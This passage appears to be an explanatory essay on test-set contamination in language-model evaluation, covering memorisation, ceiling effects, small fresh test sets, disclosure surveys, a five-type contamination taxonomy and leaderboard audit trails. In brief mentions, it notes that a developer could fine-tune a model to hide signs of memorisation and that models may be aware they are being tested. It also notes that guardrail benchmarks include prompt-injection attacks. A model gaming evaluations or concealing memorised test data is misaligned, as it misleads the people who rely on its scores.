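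Filtering out answers that show signs of recall may miss some recalled answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes questions based on the US government's life expectancy tables, which are public and probably in many models' training data. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and kept only the 4,188 of 8,261 responses that showed no sign of using those tables. The models were still overconfident on these, which is evidence that the tables weren't the whole cause of the overconfidence. But a model can use a remembered figure without mentioning its source.

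An evaluator can still report how often a model's answers express more than 90% confidence, because counting them doesn't require an answer key. This rate doesn't measure how reliable the model is.

When a result depends on an accuracy that can't be measured, a researcher can treat that accuracy as an unknown and report a limit on the result. Nandakishore studied a system in which Laya makes the decisions it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger model, but no stronger model was available to test. Laya kept 67.2% of the decisions and got 86.0% of those right, so if the stronger model has accuracy *a*, the whole system's accuracy is 0.672 × 0.860 + 0.328 × *a*. The upper limit is 90.6%, which the system would reach if the stronger model were always right. The benchmark's answers come from another AI model, so "right" means agreement with that model.

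### Comparing one model with itself

Contamination does less harm when a researcher compares a model with itself, because the same memorized material can affect both answers. Javadov and colleagues make this argument for their main experiment. They gave a model a film's plot summary without its poster, then asked it to name the film's genres and predict which genres it would name if it saw the poster. They then supplied the poster, checked whether the answer changed, and compared the new answer with the prediction. They didn't need to know the correct genres to make this comparison.

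Models underestimated how much the missing material would affect their answers. In the median setting for the film task, they predicted that their answer would change for 9.6% of inputs, but it changed for 70.1%. Across all four tasks, more answers changed than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed.

The film data was public before the models came out and may have been in their training data. If a model learned about a film in training, the poster should affect its answer less. Javadov and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate their measure, because they supply the poster and observe its effect on that particular model. Contamination does threaten the models' absolute accuracies, as they acknowledge. Given only a film's title, the open-weight models reached 60% to 93% of the score they got with both the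 plot and the poster. Some titles give away the genre, but 93% suggests that the models had often learned about the film in training.

I think the argument supports its claim about these models and these films. The 70.1% may not hold for unfamiliar films, where the poster could matter more.

The prompts were a greater threat to the result than the leak. The actual change rate was measured by comparing answers to two different prompts, one of which also asked for the self-report. Switching to that prompt changed the genres on more than half of the inputs, even when the plot and poster stayed the same. When both answers came from the same prompt, the open-weight models still changed their answers on 61% or 71% of inputs, depending on the prompt, although they had predicted 8.8%. Strict scoring also raised the actual rate, since it counted one added genre as a change. A looser rule lowered that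 rate from 72.1% to 62.9%, which still left a large gap between the predicted and actual rates.

### When the baseline is too high

When contamination raises a model's baseline *accuracy*, comparisons within that model have less room to show improvement. If the baseline is 95%, accuracy can rise by at most 5 points.

Say a calculator tool fixes 40% of a model's mistakes. On new problems, where the model's accuracy is 60%, the tool raises it to 76%, a gain of 16 points. Now take a test of which the model has memorised 87.5%. It gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 95%. The tool can only help with the remaining mistakes and raises the score to 97%. In general, if the model answers the memorised items correctly with or without the tool, then

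observed gain = (1 − *f*) × true gain

where *f* is the share of items it has memorised. Here the observed gain is an eighth of the true one. On a 250-item test it amounts to about five extra correct answers, and even if the tool spoils none, a split of five to nothing happens by chance one time in 16. A researcher could easily conclude that a very useful tool does nothing.

A high baseline causes this problem even without contamination. In the symmetry task, every model in Javadov and colleagues' study scored at least 96 from the formula alone, so adding a graph could raise a score by at most 4 points. This is a good reason to count changed answers as well as correct ones, though a changed answer isn't necessarily better.

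### When the change unlocks a memory

The ceiling hides real improvements, but contamination can also create false ones when a researcher's change makes it easier for the model to use what it has memorized.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, so the training contained no information about mathematics. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably. The same training did little for a Llama model, or made it worse.

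The Qwen model's training data almost certainly included MATH-500. When the researchers gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, which came out later, the completion rate was zero for both models. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in any model's training data. Training with correct rewards improved the Qwen model's performance on these problems, but training with random rewards gave no reliable gain.

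Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorized. They also point out that the model did much worse when questions came in a chat format, so part of the gain came from training it to handle that format. The comparison with long arithmetic expressions is also imperfect, because these expressions aren't much like competition problems.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the explanation based on memory. The researchers rewarded models for wrong answers and tracked how predictable the text of MATH-500 was to them. As training went on, the correct answers became more predictable to the Qwen model, while the problems and answers taken together became less predictable. For Llama and another model, both became less predictable. Rewards for wrong answers are unlikely to have taught the Qwen model the right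 ones.

Comparing a model with itself, before and after training or between two prompt formats, doesn't show that an improvement is real. The model may be recalling test items better, and ruling that out requires at least a few uncontaminated items.

Comparing different models is even harder, because newer models tend to be more capable and more exposed to old benchmarks. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model's results on an item's original wording and on a paraphrase. The method needs the answer key and has the same weaknesses as rewording a leaked test.

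### What a hundred new items can show

An evaluator can measure accuracy with even a small set of newly written items. If a model gets 60 of 100 right, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way.

| New items | 95% interval if the model gets 60% right |
|---|---|
| 25 | 41% to 79% |
| 50 | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |

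A margin of error of about 10 points is too wide to separate two good models, but it is often narrow enough to expose a badly inflated score. Suppose the model scored 80% on the 500 arithmetic problems and 60% on 100 new ones of equal difficulty, a difference of 20 points, give or take 10. The evaluator can say with some confidence that the old score was at least 10 points too high. She couldn't have learned this from latency or consistency data.

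If she tests two models, she should report how many items each solved that the other didn't. Suppose model A solves 70 of the 100 and model B solves 60. If A alone solved 15 items and B alone solved 5, a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 24. If A alone solved 25 and B alone solved 15, the lead is still 10 points, but a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six.

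The items also need to be independent. In Nandakishore's main test, each case included five related decisions, which made the interval about 1.19 times as wide as it would have been for unrelated decisions. The 1,000 decisions therefore gave about as much information as 710 independent ones. Similarly, a hundred questions about five documents would give much less information than a hundred questions about a hundred documents.

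Nandakishore also wrote 120 new claims about 24 invented documents, and Laya had to say whether the relevant document supported each claim. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would give 50%. Laya's accuracy was 61.7%, with an interval from 53.3% to 68.3%, compared with 85.8% on the benchmark's own yes-or-no questions. The 24-point drop shows that the benchmark score was a poor guide to performance on a similar-looking task, but it doesn't measure how much the score was inflated, because the two tasks weren't identical.

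If experts have to write and check each item, a project may only be able to produce a hundred. I'd still choose those hundred over a contaminated test of ten thousand. The evaluator should keep the new items private and preferably draw them from outside the original source.

### Reporting on a generator seeded from a benchmark

A developer who used benchmark items as seeds may have no uncontaminated benchmark score to report, but she can describe the data her generator produced. The useful figures are the generator's yield and the data's cost, variety, distance from the seeds and validity as judged by human reviewers.

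Suppose the developer who asked for 50,000 arithmetic problems based on 20 seeds from the schoolbook archive gets 45,000 outputs that contain a readable problem and answer, and 30,000 remain after she removes near-duplicates. Her *yield* is 60%. Teachers then check 200 of the remaining problems, chosen at random, and find that 180 make sense and have the right answer. Validity is 90%, with an interval of about 4 points either way, so she has roughly 27,000 good problems. If the model and the teachers cost $1,350 in total, each good problem cost about 5 cents.

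The review matters because faulty items can survive for a long time, as they did in SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a later audit that repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. That figure isn't a simple error rate, because some repairs made cheating harder rather than fixing a wrong result. Still, if a developer reports 50,000 new items without saying how many a person has checked, readers must take the items' quality largely on trust.

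Paleka and colleagues published several of these figures for their forecasting questions. They collected more than 500 questions from forecasting websites, of which 242 passed their checks. They also generated 2,621 questions from news articles and found that fewer than 5% of the recorded outcomes were wrong in their testing. For a set of 1,000 questions about events up to 2028, they showed the model six example questions at a time and removed titles that were too similar in meaning. GPT-4o checked the questions, and the researchers reviewed some themselves to improve the instructions. A model's approval is easier to get than a person's, so researchers should report which one their validity figure is based on.

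A program that compares wording can overstate variety, because it would count the bakery and library problems as different even though both take the same steps. If all 2,500 variants of each seed follow the seed's steps, the developer has 20 kinds of problem, however much the names and numbers vary. She should report how many distinct solution methods the reviewers found in their sample, and how many of the sampled problems use each one.

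To report distance from the seeds, a researcher can find the closest seed to each generated problem and measure how similar the two are in wording and meaning. She should also give the typical similarity between two unrelated problems from the archive, because the scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Yang and colleagues found that no single cut-off suits every subject, so people should also read the closest pairs. She also needs to repeat the search against all the test items, because the generating model may have memorised the benchmark and could reproduce a test item that was never among her seeds.

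A report should give validity and distance from the benchmark together. A generator that copies the benchmark will produce excellent problems with correct answers, so its validity would be close to 100%. Only the distance would show that it had created nothing new.

These figures let the developer claim that her generator makes valid arithmetic problems, with a certain degree of variety, for 5 cents each. She still has to test a model on problems from another source before she can claim that training on the generated problems makes it better at arithmetic.

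## What should a paper disclose about contamination?

A paper should identify the test items that its authors used in prompts or as seeds, state whether those items count towards the score, and give the results with and without them. It should also report any overlap the authors found between the test items and the training data, and what they could not check. Surveys suggest that few papers disclose even most of this.

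### Two surveys of current practice

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, propose that developers who report a score on a public test should also report how much of that test was in the training data, or release the data so that others can find out. They compare this to statisticians reporting a confidence interval with an estimate.

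They checked the main language models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. For each model, they read the developer's papers and web pages and searched them for words such as "contamination" and "overlap". Nine models passed, four because their training data was public and five because their developers (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published an analysis of the overlap or an account of how they filtered it out. The researchers then contacted the developers of the models that had not passed and got new information about three of those models.

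Zhang and colleagues didn't judge how well a developer had searched for overlap, so passing wasn't hard. OpenAI passed for GPT-4 with the 50-character filter that missed most of the duplicates in Spiesberger and colleagues' tests. Apple passed because it had filtered out test items before training, which Zhang and colleagues treated as reporting zero overlap.

A newer survey, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for how open developers are. None of the releases adequately reported overlap between the pretraining data and the tests, which was one of the criteria.

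The second survey applied a much stricter test, so its results don't mean that disclosure collapsed after the first. A developer had to establish the overlap for *every* relevant evaluation, and figures for a few chosen benchmarks earned no credit. Llama 3.1 passed the first survey because of Meta's published analysis but failed the second. Public training data was also enough to pass the first survey, but it earned no credit for overlap in the second. Fourteen of the 41 releases came with extensive access to training code and data. The samples also differ, because the second survey covered only models whose weights anyone can download.

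Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the one before it. Overall disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in only six. This matters for contamination because an overlap search for one model can't replace a search of its successor's data. If the data hasn't changed, the developer should say so. Islam and Zaman counted earlier documents only when a developer had said this.

### Five types, and the remedy that each one defeats

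A single overlap figure covers only one kind of exposure. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination, ordered so that the usual remedy for each type does not remove the next.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | A forum post of the bakery problem | Keep the test private and remove copies from the training data |
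| Derivative | The material behind the item | A published case report that a question writer used | Track the sources, or write items that combine several |
| Temporal | The event that settled the answer | News of an election that the model is supposed to predict | Ask about matters still open when training ended |
| Distributional | The usual pattern of the items | Thousands of other problems from the archive | Change names and numbers, or generate new items, and compare the scores |
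| Acquired | The answer, while the test is running | A web page that the model finds during the test | Isolate the test and review what the model did |

Keeping a test private therefore deals with only the first type. Suppose a benchmark builder writes new forecasting questions, tracks every source and never publishes anything. If a model finished training after the events, its training data may still include the outcomes, even though a search for matching text would find no leak.

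Seed examples can fall under more than one type of contamination. To separate direct from derivative contamination, Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. If a developer used the bakery problem as a seed and trained on close rewordings of it, a private benchmark would have prevented the exposure, so the contamination is direct. If all her seeds came from the 2,500 archive problems outside the test, keeping the test private would have made no difference, so the contamination is distributional. The library problem is harder to classify because its setting and numbers are new. An author who isn't sure which type applies should describe the seeds and let readers decide.

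The scheme has no obvious place for a scored item that appears in its own few-shot prompt. The paper's general rule puts any answer that arrives during the test in the acquired type, but the paper's definition of that type covers answers the model obtains for itself, for instance with a search tool. For a test without tools, an author could reasonably mark acquired contamination as "not applicable" even if the prompts contained the answers. Authors therefore need to disclose few-shot overlap in a separate sentence.

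### A form with room for "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues turned the five types into a form that authors attach to each published score. It has four fields:

- results for subgroups of the test items, with the number of items and an interval for each
- the testing software, its version, the computing budget and the number of attempts
- the status of each type of contamination, which can be controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable
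- whether anyone can generate fresh items from a published procedure

The form goes with the score because the people who build a benchmark can't vouch for someone else's test run. A benchmark may be free of the first four types of contamination when it comes out, but if an evaluator leaves web access on, a model can still find the answers.

An author who enters "unknown" should give one of three reasons, so that readers know whether the author lacked access or didn't look. The status may be *unverifiable*, as when an outsider tests a closed model; *not assessed*, as when a developer has the training data but never searched it; or *withheld*, when a company knows the answer but keeps it confidential.

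One of the paper's worked examples is a clinical genomics benchmark. Direct contamination is "controlled" because nobody published the scored items with their answers. Derivative contamination is "not controlled" because the items came from case reports on the web. Temporal contamination is "unknown" because outsiders can't verify when the models' training data ends. A reader learns far more from these entries than from a general statement that the authors took care to avoid contamination.

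The researchers also measured how much authors already disclose. Two outside coders read 38 model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Only 5% fully addressed direct contamination, and none fully addressed derivative contamination or covered all five types.

Those percentages are rough, because the coders often disagreed. For each of the eight things they coded, the researchers calculated κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. The median was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. When one coder coded five documents a second time, the agreement between the two rounds was 0.84. Some of the low values are misleading. On derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of the documents but κ was zero, because nearly every entry was "absent" and chance alone would produce that much agreement. On acquired contamination, they really did disagree, mostly about whether it could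 occur in a given test.

The coders also judged each document by the first capability score in its main text, so a paper with a thorough check on a later benchmark might have received a low mark. Still, only 21% of the documents mentioned controls on direct contamination, so most probably don't report them.

Nobody has tested whether authors fill in the form consistently. Filling it in consistently should be easier than coding other people's papers, since authors know what they did, but they will still have to decide which types apply.

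### Evaluation Cards and STREAM

New forms tend to go unused because busy people don't have time to fill them in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to avoid this by having software fill in most of the record. The software combines published benchmark descriptions, logs of test runs and model catalogues into one card. Developers can add only one optional field, which records whether a model or benchmark is still current.

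The system covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and it shows how little information readers usually get. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so there was nothing to compare them with. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

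This framework covers contamination only briefly. The part about preparing an evaluation puts it in one group of items with gaming and models' awareness that they are being tested. Extraction also has a more basic limit, because software can only collect what somebody has published. A card won't show that an evaluator's prompt contained three test items if she never wrote that down.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and relies on developers. It is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Developers state how many items a test has, how they graded the answers, which version of the model they tested and how uncertain the result is. The summary checklist has no entry for contamination.

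That gap may do less harm in STREAM's own field than elsewhere. A leaked test usually raises a model's score, which there makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the error is on the side of caution. When a developer wants to show that a model is good at arithmetic, the same error makes the model look better than it is. Angulo and colleagues designed their form to be used with a STREAM report or an Evaluation Card, which makes sense because each covers things the form leaves out.

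It isn't clear how many developers follow STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports with STREAM, but all three were published before it.

### Official guidance

Government bodies have published advice on evaluation, but none of it is a form for reporting contamination. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide as voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

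The guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft. Its most specific advice is to explore with two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the test, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. No item should be in more than one group, and evaluators should document how they divided the items.

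On a 250-item test, that leaves only 50 to 75 items for the score, which gives a standard error of 6 to 7 points at 60% accuracy. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb. On a small test, an evaluator would do better to tune on fewer items or on another benchmark. The guidance treats contamination mainly as a risk to weigh when choosing a benchmark and gives no format for reporting overlap.

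*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED) for the same network, recommends keeping part of every dataset private. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. It suggests that they may need to hold back a large share, because developers can use published items to generate synthetic training data.

This is good advice, but the comparison would miss a gain that raised scores equally on the public and private items, like the one on MuSR. A paper that reports such a comparison should state whether both sets of items came from the same source.

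### Reporting overlap test by test

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) includes a useful example of an overlap report. The researchers compared their guardrail, a small model that labels chatbot requests and replies as safe or unsafe, with 14 others. They searched the guardrail's training data for test items and put a dagger beside the affected scores.

A note under the table gives the overlap for each test. It was at least 27.1% for a set of Russian prompt-injection attacks (text that tries to make a chatbot ignore its instructions), 21.3% for the requests in the safety benchmark Aegis-2.0, 10.0% for the attacks in S-Eval and 3.2% for ToxicChat. The 27.1% figure is also in the abstract, so readers who skip the table will see it.

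Numbers like these let readers check whether overlap explains a score, which they couldn't do with only a warning that "some test data may overlap with training data". The Russian set has 4,417 attacks, of which about 1,200 overlapped with the training data and about 3,220 did not. The model missed four attacks in total. Even if all four were among the 3,220, it caught 99.9% of that group, so the overlap that the researchers found can't explain the high score on its own. Training on similar attacks might still have raised the score.

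Oblakov and colleagues disclose other weaknesses. Their search compared only texts in the same language, so they warn that low overlap on the English version of the same attacks doesn't show that this version is uncontaminated. They rescored their model with adjustments for the overlap. They also recalculated the ranking without three groups of tests they had built themselves, and the number of guardrails ahead of theirs rose from two to four. But nobody else can repeat the search, because the training data, their own test sets and the evaluation code are private.

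Authors would have to compare the pictures themselves to find test pictures in training data, because a search for shared text would miss a picture that appears under a completely different caption. This could happen in data like that used in *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on 30 million pictures with captions generated by other models, then tested how well it could match pictures to long descriptions.

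If such a search finds only 15 matches in a test of 1,000 pictures, the paper can list all 15 and give the score without them. Those 15 should still stay in the pool of candidates, because removing them would make every other picture slightly easier to match, and the new score would not be comparable with the score on all 1,000.

### What a disclosure could look like

Few-shot and seed examples are easier to disclose than training data, because the authors chose them. Here is a statement for an invented paper that took its few-shot examples from the 500 arithmetic test items:

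> Every prompt contained the same five solved problems, items 12, 88, 203, 310 and 467 of the test. We did not try any other prompts. We left these five items out of the main score. We searched the five examples for copies of the other 495 questions and compared the examples by hand with the most similar questions. We found no copies or rewordings. The model solved 352 of the 495 scored items, or 71.1% (95% interval 67% to 75%). With the five included, it solved 357 of 500, or 71.4%. We cannot search the model's training data, so we do not know whether it contains test items. We have published the prompt and the result for each item.

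It is useful to know that the two scores are nearly the same. The item numbers let a reader repeat the calculation without another copy of the questions being put online. If a search tool had picked different examples for each question, the authors would need to publish a log of the examples used for each one.

The second statement is for a paper with a worse problem, since its authors used the whole archive as seeds:

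> We fine-tuned the model on 50,000 problems generated from 3,000 seed examples, which were the publisher's entire archive and included all 500 test items. Our records list every problem we showed to the generator. A search for shared runs of 13 words found no test items in the training data, but it cannot detect test items whose names and numbers were changed. We do not report accuracy on the test, because no unexposed items remain and we cannot estimate what the model would have scored without this training. New problems from the same publisher would not solve this, because the training data follows the archive's patterns. We instead tested the model on 100 problems that two teachers wrote without using the archive, and it solved 60 (95% interval 50% to 70%). We do not know whether the model had seen archive problems before our training, because its developer has not released its data.

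The paper mentions the clean search result but doesn't rely on it, because that result alone would have misled almost every reader.

Many cases fall between these two. If only 20 of the 500 test items had been seeds, the paper could report the score on all 500 and on the other 480, with a warning that training on the variants may have raised both scores.

### Leaderboards and the audit trail

Disclosure in a paper doesn't help someone who sees only the leaderboard. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Alongside the scores, a leaderboard would show how the tasks were reviewed, which were removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, what was done to limit leaks and how much uncertainty remains. It would also show a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.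 Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard when they advertise results on their own private benchmarks.

His main example is SWE-bench Verified and its replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI reported that many tasks in both were faulty, but Ganhotra points out that it didn't publish the verdict on each task. Other evaluators therefore can't use its findings to drop the faulty tasks and rescore their models. Publishing a list of task numbers would take very little effort.

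He also observes that developers already attach warnings to their own scores. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in three versions of SWE-bench. He proposes that such a warning and a score on the cleaner tasks appear wherever the main score does.

The proposal works best for faults in the benchmark, because whoever runs the leaderboard can review the tasks once and apply the results to every model. For leaks, an audit trail would need a separate entry for each model, and many entries would be "unknown".

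### Can readers believe it, and will authors do it?

Authors write these disclosures themselves, and readers often can't verify them. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that their form makes a missing claim easy to notice but can't prevent a false one.

Some claims about contamination are easier to check than others. Anyone can check a claim about few-shot examples if the authors publish the prompts. Published training data can expose mistakes that the authors missed, as it did for the Soofi consortium. Claims about private training data are the hardest to check. Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer could fine-tune a model to hide them.

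When details are too sensitive to print, STREAM (McCaslin et al.) recommends that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. A company could do the same with its training data by letting an auditor search it for test items and publish the overlap.

Another option is to rely less on developers' reports. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that uses data developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It starts with models that handle both text and images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Keeping the data private should prevent direct contamination, but not necessarily derivative contamination.

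An evaluator who tests a closed model can't see its training data, so "unknown, unverifiable" is a complete and honest answer about that data. She should still describe her own prompts and seeds. She can also test for distributional contamination by changing names and numbers, which requires no access to the training data. The developer has less excuse for answering "unknown", because it chooses which benchmarks to advertise and can search its training data for them. It can publish the results without releasing the data.

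The strongest objection to disclosing contamination is that it may hurt authors more than staying silent would. Cursor drew criticism in July 2026 after it disclosed a leak. In the comparison of guardrails, the HiveTraceGuard-Pro row has five daggers, while most rivals' rows have none. A hurried reader could take it for the most contaminated model in the table, when it may only be the one whose training data the researchers could search.

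The table's format causes much of this problem, because a blank looks the same as a clean result. If journals and leaderboards required a contamination entry for every score, most of those rivals would be marked "unknown", and a measured overlap of 3.2% would look good by comparison. Authors might then write "unknown" everywhere to avoid checking, so they must also give the reason it is unknown. An author who had the data and wrote "not assessed" would be admitting that she never checked.
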